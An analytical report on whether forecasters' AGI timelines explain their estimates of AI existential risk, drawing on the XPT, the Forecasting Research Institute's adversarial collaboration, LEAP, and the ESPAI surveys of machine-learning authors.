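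For selection into groups to produce the pattern, both beliefs have to affect who joins. If people joined only because they were worried, and worry had nothing to do with timelines, members would have the same average timeline as everyone else. One reader of the 2026 survey argued that both beliefs matter, because leaders in AI safety tend to have high concern and, to a lesser extent, early timelines. Anyone who thinks AGI is very far off, the reader argued, has less reason to make a career of AI safety. The reader also pointed out that people worried about AI's present harms often call themselves AI ethicists and are unlikely to attend a summit on existential security.

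### A narrow range of dates

Selection can also weaken a correlation by narrowing the range of dates. When a group selects on dates only, the correlation inside it is:

r(group) = r × u ÷ √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Here r is the correlation in the population, and u is the standard deviation of the group's dates divided by the population's. The term r²u² is the variation in risk that dates still explain within the group, and 1 − r² is the variation from everything else, which selection on dates does not change. If r is −0.5 and the group's dates are 30% as spread out as the population's, the correlation within the group weakens to −0.15 ÷ √0.7725, or about −0.17.

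That degree of narrowing is plausible for the safety leaders. The middle half of their dates spans five years (2031 to 2036), compared with 26 years for the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 experts. The ratio is about 0.19, though the two surveys asked different questions. At that ratio, a correlation of −0.5 would weaken to −0.11.

Applying the formula in reverse gives an estimate of the correlation in a wider population. With a ratio of 0.3, the leaders' −0.25 corresponds to about −0.65, but the margin of error grows too, and the 95% interval would run from about −0.88 to +0.03. The correction also assumes that the field doesn't select people by how worried they are, and it very probably does. No safety leader in the survey put the risk below 5%, while in the XPT, according to one commenter who went through the results, the middle 90% of estimates for extinction from AI ran from less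 than one in a million to 37%.

### Disputes over who took part

The organisers of the 2026 survey acknowledged that it probably leans towards people who had already concluded that existential risks deserve attention. In the comments, one critic said that they had selected heavily for agreement with a particular cluster of views within effective altruism, and the organiser who replied thought this fair for an event about existential risk. Another commenter listed five other clusters with their own thought leaders:

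- the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), known for its pessimism about controlling AI
- the campaign to pause AI development
- academic machine learning
- people who study the social and political side of AI safety
- the AI company Anthropic

An attendee thought that about two and a half of these five were decently represented.

This matters for the correlation as well as the averages. The summit may have had too few academics, who might give late dates and low risk, and too few of the most alarmed people. If so, it lost respondents at both ends of the range, and the correlation among attendees is probably weaker than in the field as a whole. The organiser's main defence was that attendees still disagreed widely, which is clearly true of risk but less so of dates.

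The XPT's full report confirms the gap in attendance at effective altruism meetups (42% of experts and 9% of superforecasters) and adds that the expert sample "drew heavily" from that community. The organisers recruited experts through organisations working on existential risk, university departments and research labs, and advertised on blogs and Twitter. In the year before the tournament, 44% of experts had spent more than 200 hours working directly on causes related to existential risk, compared with 11% of superforecasters. The percentages are self-reported, and those for experts cover all 80, of whom 32 specialised in AI. Attending a meetup is also weak evidence of what someone believes, or of whether they believed it before they went.

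Survey respondents also select themselves. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* makes this point about Müller and Bostrom's survey, which went to about 550 people, of whom 170 replied. Those least inclined to speculate might have thought the subject silly and ignored the invitation. They would probably have given late dates and low risk, so their absence would make a group look more worried than it is and perhaps weaken the correlation within it.

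### Picking up views from colleagues

People can also join a group before they share its beliefs. Someone might join an AI safety organisation for an interesting job, with no firm opinions, and a year later give the same timeline and risk estimate as their colleagues.

There is some reason to think this happens with timelines. In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, Clarke (2022) suspected that only a small fraction of the people who state a timeline had worked one out for themselves. They might all be treating one another's views as independent evidence when everything they know traces back to the same ten or so people. In a follow-up, *Deference on AI timelines*, Clarke (2023) asked 91 users of two online forums, the EA Forum and LessWrong, whom they deferred to most. The most common answers were themselves and Ajeya Cotra, who had written a well-known timelines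 forecast. The survey gives only a rough picture, because anyone could respond and respondents may have differed on how much thought makes a view one's own. In interviews with people in the field for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), common criticisms included insularity and too little independent thought.

If Clarke's suspicion were right, the correlation of −0.25 among the safety leaders would be even less certain than it looks. For example, if the 59 attendees had copied both answers from ten people, each copied about equally often, the survey would contain only ten independent opinions, and the 95% interval for the correlation would run from roughly −0.76 to +0.45.

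Deference is easy to mistake for shared information because both can produce the same survey answers. If ten researchers read the same results about AI progress and each concludes that AGI will arrive by 2033, they have all judged the evidence, even though their answers aren't independent. If nine of them took the date from the tenth, only one has judged it. New evidence that the tenth researcher hasn't yet commented on could distinguish the two cases, since people who defer should wait for the comment before changing their forecasts and the others should respond without waiting.

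Between 2022 and 2026, the superforecasters moved towards the experts' dates. This looks more like a response to shared information, since AI advanced a great deal in those years and the superforecasters remained a fairly separate community. Direct persuasion seems to have had little effect. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the journal article on the XPT, reports that after four months of discussion neither the specialists nor the superforecasters had materially moved the other side.

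That result is weaker evidence against social influence than it seems. One participant described a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, where feedback often took more than a week. Colleagues who see each other every day and depend on each other for jobs have far more influence. People may also resist the other side's views while absorbing their own side's, and some participants reported pressures of that kind. One, who put the risk of extinction from AI at 22%, thought others had treated the 10% estimates in the background material as the "doomer" position and hadn't wanted to sound crazier than that. Another recalled that perhaps an eighth of their group had reused a published model of the risk with their own numbers.

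Critics of the 2026 survey raised a similar worry about the memos that attendees could read beforehand. Several memos by prominent people argued for more attention to humans using AI to seize power, and attendees then favoured spending more on that problem. The organiser answered that attendees' votes had determined which memos got attention after the start, and that many people had probably filled in the survey before reading any. The dispute is about spending priorities, which a memo could change without changing someone's date or risk estimate.

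Social influence can produce a correlation within a group if it moves some members further than others. If all members adopt the group's two answers and differ only by chance, their dates and risk estimates will be unrelated. But suppose outsiders typically give a date of 2060 and a risk of 1%, the group's position is 2035 and 25%, and members have moved different distances from the outsiders' position to the group's. Someone who has moved 60% of the way will say 2045 and about 15%, and someone who has moved 80% of the way will say 2040 and about 20%. The correlation within the group will then be negative, even if nobody has ever reasoned from a date to a risk. If time in the group determines how far people have moved, the correlation should mostly disappear among members who joined at the same time.

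### A general sense of doom

Heninger proposed that people's answers to many questions may come from one underlying feeling about how badly things will go, which he called a general factor of doom. He got the idea from a survey of climate experts. Those who expected severe damage and had little confidence in current efforts were more opposed to geoengineering, such as deliberately cooling the planet. He found this backwards, because people who think the situation is desperate should be more open to other options. He guessed that they had first decided how doomed the climate was and then given the gloomy answer to each question.

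He suspected that something similar happens in AI alignment, though he said he had no good evidence. He proposed testing this by asking AI safety researchers specific questions and seeing how closely their answers correlate. The questions would include when AGI will arrive, how hard it is to teach an AI a value system, whether minor failures will come before catastrophic ones, and how hard it is to enforce good governance. Some pairs of answers ought to be related, but it would be surprising if all of them were. He also suggested checking whether people who are gloomy about AI are gloomy about other fields.

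Readers gave two good replies. One was that the climate experts may have been consistent, because people who want deep cuts in emissions can see geoengineering as a rival to their preferred policy. The other was that timelines, the speed of takeoff and the chance of catastrophe should be closely related. Someone who thinks current research will accidentally produce AGI with little warning has reason to expect it soon, to expect it to advance fast, and to worry that nobody will be ready. But the commenter who made this second point couldn't see why the same view should also lead people to think governments are incapable of cooperating, although the two often go together. Correlations between beliefs with no apparent logical link would be much better evidence for a general factor.

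The XPT comes closest to Heninger's check across fields. The Forecasting Research Institute found that predictions about risk were highly correlated across topics, so participants who gave higher estimates for AI tended to give higher ones for biological and nuclear risks too. This is the strongest evidence for a general outlook, but the correlation could have other causes. Some people may never write down a probability below 1%, whatever the subject. Someone who expects powerful AI soon could reasonably expect it to make engineered pandemics or nuclear war more likely. Part of the correlation may also come from differences between the groups, since the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave 9%.

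One reader suggested that such an outlook comes from personality. Experts willing to spend months in an unusual tournament may be especially open to unorthodox ideas, and worried participants may be more prone to see the world as dangerous. Nobody seems to have tested this. The reader sensibly proposed giving participants a personality test and recruiting academics from unrelated subjects as a third group.

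Some evidence counts against a general gloom that affects every answer. The XPT participants most and least concerned about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators, though such gloom should have made their answers differ there too. Heninger's spot check also found no visible correlations, but it covered machine-learning authors rather than safety researchers.

In August 2020, *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, ac and jonasschuett, 2021) asked 135 researchers in AI safety and governance how likely various scenarios were, and 75 replied. The scenarios included a single hostile superintelligence, a gradual loss of influence to AIs that pursue easily measured goals, a war made worse by AI, and deliberate misuse. Clarke later reported only weak correlations between the scenarios. If a general sense of doom shaped the answers, one might expect a person who finds one scenario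 likely to find the others likely too.

But the question's wording removes most of the effect being tested for. Respondents gave the probability of each scenario assuming that an AI catastrophe had already happened, so a researcher who thinks catastrophe is 90% likely and one who thinks it is 1% likely could give identical answers. The probabilities of the six options, including "other scenarios", also had to add up to roughly 100%. If they add up to exactly 100% and have equal variances, the average correlation between them is −0.2, whatever people believe. Respondents were also asked to skip scenarios they had thought about for less than an hour, and Clarke noted that the correlations might have been stronger without this instruction.

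The survey is better evidence about conformity. Clarke and colleagues concluded that researchers disagreed considerably about which scenarios were most likely. For every scenario, at least one respondent put its probability at 70% or more, but the medians for the five named scenarios were 10% to 12.5%. The median respondent rated their confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. If members of the field were copying beliefs from one another in 2020, those beliefs didn't include one shared account of how a catastrophe would happen.

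### Telling the explanations apart

A general outlook produces a correlation between the two answers equal to the product of its correlations with each. If it accounts for a quarter of the variation in people's dates and a quarter of the variation in their risk estimates, it correlates at 0.5 with each (ignoring signs), and the answers correlate at −0.25. If it accounts for half of the variation in each, the answers correlate at −0.5.

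Suppose that outlook accounts for half the variance in each answer, and that the gloomiest tenth of such a population joins the safety field. Members average 1.24 standard deviations above the population on both nearness and risk, the same as when the field selected on the sum of two unrelated beliefs. But the correlation between dates and risk among members is about −0.14, compared with +0.71 in the earlier case. Individual answers would therefore make it easy to tell the two cases apart, which is impossible from the group averages alone.

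| Explanation | Correlation of dates and risk inside the group | What else should be true |
|---|---|---|
| People join if either belief is strong enough to make up for the other | Positive | The members already differed from other people before they joined |
| People join only if both beliefs are strong | About zero | Same |
| Everyone adopts the group's answers | About zero | Members' views change after they join |
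| Members adopt the group's answers to different degrees | Negative | The correlation weakens among people who joined at the same time |
| A general outlook affects both answers | Negative, but weak if the group selects on outlook | The answers also correlate with views on unrelated dangers |

The 95% interval for the safety leaders' correlation runs from −0.48 to +0.01. That is hard to reconcile with the strong positive correlation in the first row, but it is compatible with the rest of the table and with timelines having a real effect on risk estimates.

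Researchers could test whether a gloomy outlook explains the pattern by also asking forecasters about other risks, such as asteroids and antibiotic resistance. *Taming Entanglement* describes how holding a common cause fixed removes the correlation between its effects, so if outlook were the whole explanation, AI timelines and risk estimates should be unrelated among people who are equally gloomy about those other risks. To separate selection from influence, researchers could survey applicants to AI safety fellowships, including those who are turned down, before the fellowships start and again two years later. If the successful applicants already had short timelines and high risk estimates when they applied, the field attracted people who already held those views. If the two groups began alike and only the successful applicants changed, they probably learned those views from their colleagues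 or the work.

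## How much of the gap in risk between groups do timelines account for?

Timelines for AGI account for roughly a fifth of the gap in risk forecasts between AI experts and superforecasters in the 2022 XPT, and some methods give a smaller share. Timelines for AI powerful enough to overwhelm humanity may account for much more, but that share is hard to estimate because a person's date for such AI also depends on how well they think humans will keep control.

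### Swapping one number at a time

After the tournament, the organisers asked participants how likely AGI was by 2070, and how likely human extinction was by 2100 if AGI arrived by 2070. Multiplying the two answers gives the part of a group's risk that comes from AGI arriving by 2070. The organisers asked the same questions about transformative AI, which they defined by a year of explosive economic growth. The arrival probabilities are medians reported by Hadshar.

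| Median answer | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2070 | 13% | 20% | 1.5 |
| Extinction by 2100, given AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| Product | 0.13% | 1.2% | 9.2 |
| Transformative AI by 2070 | 3.8% | 15% | 3.9 |
| Extinction by 2100, given transformative AI by 2070 | 1% | 3% | 3 |
| Product | 0.038% | 0.45% | 11.8 |

For AGI, the superforecasters' product would rise from 0.13% to 0.20% if they adopted the experts' timeline but kept their own view of the danger, and to 0.78% if they adopted the experts' view of the danger instead. Disagreement about the danger therefore contributes much more to the gap here than disagreement about timelines.

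Putting a percentage on this requires a choice of scale. In percentage points, the answer depends on which number one swaps first. The whole gap is 1.07 points. Swapping the timeline first closes 0.07 points, or 7% of it, but swapping the timeline after the conditional risk closes 0.42 points, or 39%. Ratios avoid this problem, because the experts' timeline multiplies the product by 1.54 in either order. Logarithms turn the multiplications into additions, so each factor gets a definite share:

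timelines' share = ln(20 ÷ 13) ÷ ln(1.2 ÷ 0.13) = 0.43 ÷ 2.22 = 19%

### Why the definition changes the answer

For transformative AI, the same calculation gives 1.37 ÷ 2.47, so timelines account for about 56% of the gap. In the previous calculation they accounted for only a minor part, even though the same people answered both questions in the same survey.

The main reason is that a timeline for explosive growth depends on how much someone expects AI to change the economy, as well as on when they expect AGI. A person can expect machines that replace human workers and still doubt that the economy will explode, perhaps because factories and laws change slowly. If explosive growth requires AGI, the experts' answers imply a 75% chance of explosive growth by 2070 given AGI by then (15 ÷ 20), while the superforecasters' imply only 29% (3.8 ÷ 13). This disagreement over how much AI would change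 the world affects the timeline when the question is about growth, but only the conditional risk when it is about AGI.

Disagreement over the date of AGI accounts for 17% of the 11.8-fold gap for transformative AI, nearly the same share as before. Disagreement over whether AGI would bring explosive growth accounts for 38%, and disagreement over how dangerous the result would be accounts for 44% (the shares don't add up to 100% because of rounding).

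The experts' conditional risk also fell from 6% to 3%, which is odd because explosive growth sounds like the more dramatic event. They may have found explosive growth reassuring, since a year of record growth can only happen if people are alive and the economy is working. If their conditional risk had stayed at 6%, timelines would have accounted for 43% of the gap instead of 56%.

### What the multiplication leaves out

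The products are lower than the risk the same people had reported in the tournament. Among those who took the later survey, the median unconditional estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.225% for superforecasters and 2% for AI experts, compared with products of 0.13% and 1.2%. Some of the difference presumably comes from the chance that AGI arrives between 2071 and 2100, and some from the chance that AI kills everyone without counting as AGI.

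For the totals to match, the risk without AGI by 2070 would have to be about 0.11% for superforecasters and 1% for experts. With this risk included, giving the superforecasters the experts' timeline raises their estimate from 0.225% to 0.29%, and giving the experts the superforecasters' timeline lowers theirs from 2% to 1.65%. Timelines then account for 9% to 11% of the gap. This is probably too low, because the calculation treats any disagreement about dates after 2070 as disagreement about danger.

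The result for transformative AI changes even more. The calculated products cover less than a quarter of each group's reported risk, so the 56% applies to a small part of the disagreement. When the rest of the risk is included, timelines account for between 3% and 15% of the gap.

The product of two medians also need not equal the median of the individual products. Suppose three people give AGI probabilities of 5%, 20% and 80%, and conditional risks of 6%, 1% and 50% in the same order. The medians are 20% and 6%, which multiply to 1.2%, but the three people's products are 0.3%, 0.2% and 40%, with a median of 0.3%. Measuring how far this distorts the XPT figures would require the individual answers.

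The unpaid survey was also a weaker measure than the tournament. Participants answered alone between November 2022 and February 2023, some before ChatGPT's release and some after. The survey's extinction question gave no details, while the tournament's question specified AI as the cause and defined extinction precisely.

Only 23 AI experts answered, and their median for AGI was lower than the 25% from experts in all fields. If their median had also been 25%, timelines would have accounted for 27% of the AGI gap.

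Their answers about growth are even less reliable. The AI experts' median was 15% for a year of explosive growth by 2070 but only 5% for the same event by 2100, so at least some of them contradicted themselves. The superforecasters' medians were inconsistent in the same way, but by less, at 3.8% and 3%. Using the 2100 figures instead of the 2070 ones cuts timelines' share of the gap from 56% to about 32%.

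### How soon would the danger follow?

The tournament allows another check because participants also forecast whether Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists by 2030, 2050 and 2100, the same deadlines as for extinction. If AI can cause extinction only after AGI exists, the ratio of the two groups' AGI forecasts shows how much of the gap in risk timelines account for at each deadline.

| Deadline | AGI affirmed: superforecasters, AI experts | Extinction from AI: superforecasters, AI experts | Timelines' share |
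|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1%, 9% | 0.0001%, 0.02% | 41% |
| 2050 | 20.5%, 46% | 0.03%, 1.1% | 22% |
| 2100 | 74.8%, 87% | 0.38%, 3% | 7% |

Only five AI experts forecast Bostrom's view, so the exact shares mean little. The decline is still to be expected. Both groups thought AGI likely by 2100, so disagreement about when it will arrive can explain little of an eightfold difference in risk over the century.

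In the table, danger begins when AGI arrives, but the superforecasters may not have seen it that way. The later survey also asked about extinction by 2200, again assuming AGI by 2070. With the extra century, the superforecasters' median rose from 1% to 3%, while the experts' rose only from 6% to 7%. Taken at face value, these medians imply that the superforecasters expected two-thirds of the risk to come after 2100, while the experts expected only one-seventh of it to come that late.

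So part of the sixfold gap in conditional risk is a disagreement about timing. Of the original 9.2-fold gap, 19% comes from the date of AGI, about 42% from how quickly extinction would follow, and 38% from whether it would happen by 2200 at all. The two timing components together account for about 62%. That estimate depends on the difference between 1% and 3%, two round numbers that people may pick without much thought, but it suggests that the date that matters is later than the arrival of AGI.

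### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned participants

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute looked for the causes of the gap more directly by running an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find evidence that would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project. The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had each given extinction from AI a probability of less than 1% in the XPT. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. The institute found them partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study.

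The two sides argued on an online forum for eight weeks. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for questions that might settle their disagreement. The sceptics, who put in far more hours, also read background material on AI risk, and most attended sessions with outside experts.

Few participants changed their estimates much. The concerned group's median for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' barely changed and ended at 0.12%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to how policymakers and the public had responded to AI, not to the sceptics' arguments. The two groups' final estimates didn't overlap, as the sceptics' highest was 2% and the concerned group's lowest was 2.4%. Each side could summarise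 the other's best arguments well, so simple misunderstanding is unlikely to explain the gap. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues later published the study as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (*Risk Analysis*, 2025).

A catastrophe in this study meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The two groups' median probabilities that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years were 1% and 32%. This gap is 32-fold, compared with 167-fold for catastrophe, so about a third of the catastrophe gap, on a logarithmic scale, comes from doubts that AI would go as far as causing extinction or such a long collapse. Many sceptics stressed how hard it would be to kill everyone, including people in remote places.

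The study also allows a second decomposition. The concerned group's median probability of a year with more than 15% growth by 2070 was 43%, and the sceptics' was 2%. Conditional on such growth, the concerned group put the risk of catastrophe at 26% and the sceptics at 0.5%. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated from participants' other answers that the risks without such growth were 19.75% and 0.10%.

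If the sceptics adopted the concerned group's 43%, their overall risk would rise from about 0.11% to 0.27%. If the concerned group adopted the sceptics' 2%, its risk would fall from 22.4% to 19.9%. Timelines for explosive growth therefore account for 17% of the gap in the first case and 2% in the second. The concerned group's risk hardly depends on growth, perhaps because a year of such growth would mean that extremely capable AI had existed that long without killing everyone. One concerned participant lowered their estimate for this reason, and the same reasoning may have reassured the XPT experts.

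These shares don't apply to experts and superforecasters in general, since the institute chose participants because they disagreed strongly. But if dates for growth were the main source of such a large disagreement, swapping them should have narrowed it much more.

### What would change their minds?

Participants and organisers suggested about 250 "cruxes", questions whose answers would change people's estimates of the risk of catastrophe. Nearly all of those that reached the forecasting stage would resolve by 2030. One of the best was whether an evaluation group such as METR would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down in the real world. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, learning the answer should narrow the 22.7-percentage-point gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant by 1.2 points.

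Part of this result is arithmetic, so it is weaker evidence that near-term progress is irrelevant than it seems. The median sceptic said that such a finding would raise their estimate tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, but gave it only a 1% chance of happening. A person at 0.1% can't consistently think they have more than a 10% chance of ending up above 1%, or their estimate would already be higher. Someone who is nearly certain will therefore expect their estimate to change little, even if a surprise would change it a lot.

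Some popular measures of AI progress turned out to be uninformative. Average US economic growth of at least 4% a year until 2030 would have left the median risk estimate in both groups unchanged. The median participant in each group also wouldn't have changed their estimate if AI had written both chart-topping apps and review articles published in good journals. More than half of each group saw no clear link between growth and AI risk, and many didn't find 4% growth very surprising. Greater progress could still change their estimates.

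For each group, the most informative question that resolves by 2030 was whether its own peers would change their minds. If the median XPT superforecaster came to give extinction from AI at least a 5% chance, the median sceptic would go to 1%. If at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates of catastrophe, the median concerned participant would go from 25% to 6%, but the median sceptic would not move.

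Rosenberg and colleagues think participants were probably treating their peers as a source of information. If people whose judgement you trust change their minds, they have probably seen something important. That could be evidence about timelines, control or anything else, so the result doesn't show which belief produced the gap. But it makes it less likely that either group would respond mechanically to a new date for AGI.

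### Is the relevant timeline the one for AGI?

The simplest reading of these results is that timelines are a minor cause of the gap. Both sides in the 2023 study gave about a 90% chance that powerful AI, able to outperform humans across nearly the whole economy, would exist by 2100, so their dates for such AI can't explain a 167-fold gap in risk over the same century.

Another reading is that powerful AI was the wrong milestone. The sceptics' median date for AI displacing humans as the main force in the world was four centuries later than the concerned group's. One sceptic said their view would be "substantially different" for the 22nd century or later. This sceptic thought AGI or superintelligence would take longer to arrive, would then need more time to become misaligned, and would then take a long time to try to kill everyone.

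The share of the gap that these later dates explain depends on how each group spreads its probability over the years. If displacement has the same chance of happening every year from 2023, the sceptics' median of 2450 implies a 12% chance by 2100, and the other group's median of 2045 implies 91%. That difference would account for about 40% of the gap in risk. If the sceptics instead gave displacement only a 1% chance by 2100, the difference would account for 88%.

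However, the date of displacement depends on how safe a person thinks AI is, as well as on when they expect it to become capable enough. The question compared AI's power over humans with the power that humans had over other species in 2023. A person might give a late date because they think such capable AI is centuries away, or because they think it will come soon but people will keep it under control. In the second case the date is late because the person thinks AI is safe, so using it to explain their low estimate of risk is partly circular. A reader of the institute's summary raised a similar problem, asking whether displacement would include humans who defer to trustworthy AI advisers or gradually turn themselves into artificial minds.

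The institute's list of the main disagreements supports a mixed view. It includes one timeline, the time until AI far exceeds humans in every relevant domain, and three disagreements that aren't about timelines: how often AI would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

Scott Alexander's *The Extinction Tournament* (2023) describes Peter McCluskey as one of the more worried superforecasters in the XPT. McCluskey guessed that about half of his group's dispute over whether AI would have a big impact this century came from disagreement about how powerful it would become. He saw only a small part of the tournament, and his guess concerns AI's impact rather than extinction, but it fits the idea that "AGI by 2070" leaves out much of what people disagreed about. He wished the debates had concentrated on when unaligned AGI would become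 dangerous and how suddenly AGI would go from human to superhuman ability.

An argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith allows a rougher test, because he put a number on each step. He considered AI that has advanced abilities, makes plans and understands its strategic position, and gave these probabilities for 2070, each assuming the steps before it:

- 65% that such systems are possible and affordable to build
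- 80% that people have strong incentives to build and deploy them
- 40% that systems which don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones which do
- 65% that some deployed systems seek power in ways that do serious damage, such as more than $1 trillion's worth

These multiply to 13.5%, and two further steps, from serious damage to permanent disempowerment and from there to existential catastrophe, bring his original estimate down to about 5%. Someone who was certain such systems would be possible by 2070, but agreed with his other estimates, would get only about 8%. Replacing his 65% with the superforecasters' 13% for AGI would give 1%, still almost eight times their product of 0.13%. By that comparison, timelines account for about 44% of the gap between Carlsmith and the superforecasters. This share is larger than the 19% for the XPT experts mainly because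 his 65% is so much higher than their 20%. It is very approximate, since Carlsmith's systems aren't quite AGI and disempowerment isn't extinction.

One XPT participant distrusted long chains like this because people who can't picture a step clearly tend to give it a probability near 50%. Six steps at 60% each multiply to 4.7%, so a chain can produce a figure near 5% even when the forecaster knows little. The same habit would distort any attempt to identify which step causes the disagreement.

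The reader who objected to the displacement question suggested asking instead when AI will be as far above present-day humans in ability as humans are above field mice. This question would measure expectations about capability without asking who ends up in charge. If sceptics still gave dates in the 2400s, timing could well account for most of the gap. If they gave dates this century, most of the gap would have to come from their views about control, AI's goals and human resilience.

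## Does a person's risk estimate move when their timeline moves?

Forecasters who expect advanced AI sooner tend to give higher risk estimates, but nobody seems to have measured whether their risk estimates change when their timelines do. Between 2022 and 2024, the typical date given by machine-learning authors moved about 17 years earlier. Their median risk estimate stayed the same in 2023, then doubled in 2024. But mostly different people answered each time, so this is weak evidence about individuals.

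### Stated risk for different arrival dates

The simplest approach is to ask someone how high the risk would be for several arrival dates. elifland did this in the 2022 forum thread, knowing of no earlier survey that had asked how risk depends on timelines, and gave these answers:

| AGI arrives | Probability of arrival then | Existential catastrophe, given arrival then |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 1% | 65% |
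| 2025–2030 | 8% | 60% |
| 2030–2040 | 28% | 55% |
| 2040–2060 | 25% | 50% |
| After 2060 | 38% | 45% |

The risk is slightly lower for later dates. Suppose elifland moved the 38% chance of arrival after 2060 to the 2030s and left the last column unchanged. The median AGI date would move from about 2050 to about 2036, and the overall risk would rise by less than four percentage points, from 50.45% to 54.25%. This 14-year change is as large as the gap in dates between AI experts and superforecasters in the XPT.

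These are one person's numbers, and elifland called them a very rough translation of intuitions. They change in even steps of five points, so they seem to reflect a general judgment that sooner is somewhat worse, rather than five separate estimates. Other readers could answer through a linked poll, but at least one person voted twice by mistake. A median for each date also wouldn't show how any one reader's risk estimate varies with the date.

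LEAP provides a much larger sample. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the median expert forecasts of mass death from AI by three deadlines. Under slow progress, the medians were 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. Under rapid progress, they were 1%, 5% and 10%.

A simple delay can't explain these figures. The estimated risk reaches 1% by 2030 under rapid progress and by 2050 under slow progress. If slow progress only delayed the danger by those 20 years, the slow-progress risk by 2100 would be about 8%, the same as the rapid-progress risk by 2080, but the median expert gave only 2%. Experts seem to think either that slow progress before 2030 would continue for decades or that AI is safer when it develops gradually.

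When experts suppose rapid progress, nearly all of the extra catastrophic risk they forecast seems to come from AI. The institute calculated the share of all catastrophic risk this century that each respondent attributed to AI, and the median was 67% under rapid progress and about 30% under slow progress. If AI's 2% risk under slow progress is 30% of the total, other causes account for about 4.7%. Under rapid progress, the median expert gave 15% for a catastrophe from any cause and 10% for one from AI, which leaves 5% for other causes. These estimates for other causes are rough because they combine medians.

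The slow scenario may not be very slow. The institute describes it as a world in which AI is merely a capable assistant to human workers, but *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) argues that the slowest scenario in the panel's first report described AGI, or something close to it, by the end of 2030. If the 2026 scenario has the same problem, the fivefold difference is between risk estimates for fast progress and for even faster progress, and experts might give a lower estimate still if they supposed that AI had stalled.

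### Supposing a late date and being persuaded of one

One commenter on elifland's thread noticed a problem with all forecasts of this kind. The commenter had short timelines and had often said that things would probably be fine if Ajeya Cotra and Paul Christiano were right about their longer ones. But when asked to suppose that AGI arrived late, the commenter gave a higher risk than expected.

The two views are consistent. Someone who expects AGI soon and then supposes that it arrives in 2042 has to imagine why it took so long. Cotra may have been basically right about how hard AGI is to build, or a frightening accident in 2025 may have led to a ban that lasted 15 years, until North Korea built AGI anyway. The commenter thought worlds like the second were probably more dangerous, because by then AI would be cheaper to make, more unused computing power would have accumulated, and takeoff would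 be faster.

With only these two explanations, the conditional risk is:

risk given 2042 = P(AGI was hard, given 2042) × risk if it was hard + P(ban, given 2042) × risk after a ban

Suppose two people agree that the risk of catastrophe is 30% if AGI arrives in 2042 because it was hard to build, and 70% if it arrives then because a ban delayed it. One has short timelines and considers the two explanations equally likely given a 2042 arrival, so their conditional risk is 50%. The other accepts Cotra's reasons for a late date and gives the first explanation 90%, so their conditional risk is 34%. Their estimates for the same arrival date differ by 16 points, even though they agree on the risk under each explanation.

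People with short timelines may therefore understate, in their conditional forecasts, how far their risk estimates would fall if someone persuaded them that AGI was far off. Sceptics may overstate how far their estimates would rise if they came to expect AGI soon. Someone who expects AGI in 2100 and supposes that it arrives in 2030 may picture a freak breakthrough that nobody prepared for. If they instead became convinced that ordinary progress would produce AGI by 2030, they might expect more familiar systems and worry less. The experts who imagined rapid progress for LEAP and the XPT participants who supposed AGI by 2070 could have overstated the effect of timing for this reason.

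Tracking one person's forecasts over time avoids this problem, but whatever changes their timeline may also change their risk estimate directly. People usually adopt a later date because of a claim about how AI works. Someone who decides that AGI needs several more scientific breakthroughs might also decide that alarming behaviour in today's AI systems is irrelevant to AGI. Their risk estimate could then fall mainly because of the second conclusion.

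### Three waves of one survey

Three recent waves of ESPAI surveyed machine-learning authors about both dates and risk. AI Impacts published the 2022 and 2023 results, and the 2024 figures come from Portfolio. The last column covers the basic question about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment.

| Wave | Respondents | Response rate | 50% date for HLMI | Median risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
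| Summer 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2059 | 5% |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 5% |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 10% |

AI Impacts later gave the 2022 date as 2060. Either way, the date moved at least 12 years earlier in the next wave, while the risk medians collected in both waves did not change. The median stayed at 10% for a catastrophe from loss of control and at 5% for an extremely bad outcome if HLMI exists. The average for an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%. Between 2023 and 2024, the date moved by only five years, but the median for the basic question doubled.

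That doubling overstates the change in people's answers, because people favour round numbers and a median can jump from one to the next when a few of them change their answers. In 2022, 48% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 10%, and the median was 5%. In 2024, across all versions of the extinction question, 51% gave at least 10%, just enough to put the median at 10%. The questions differ, but a difference of three percentage points in the share of respondents was enough to separate the two medians. The average answer to the basic question rose only from 16.2% in 2023 to 18.3% in 2024.

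The flat median risk estimate from 2022 to 2023 is also only weak evidence that timelines don't affect risk estimates. AI Impacts calculates the HLMI date by fitting a curve to each person's answers and averaging the curves, so a small change in many people's answers moves the date. The median risk estimate is much less sensitive because people tend to answer in round numbers. In elifland's forecast, each year of delay lowers the risk by roughly a hundredth of its value. At that rate, a date 12 years earlier would raise a 5% estimate to about 5.6%, and most people would still write 5%.

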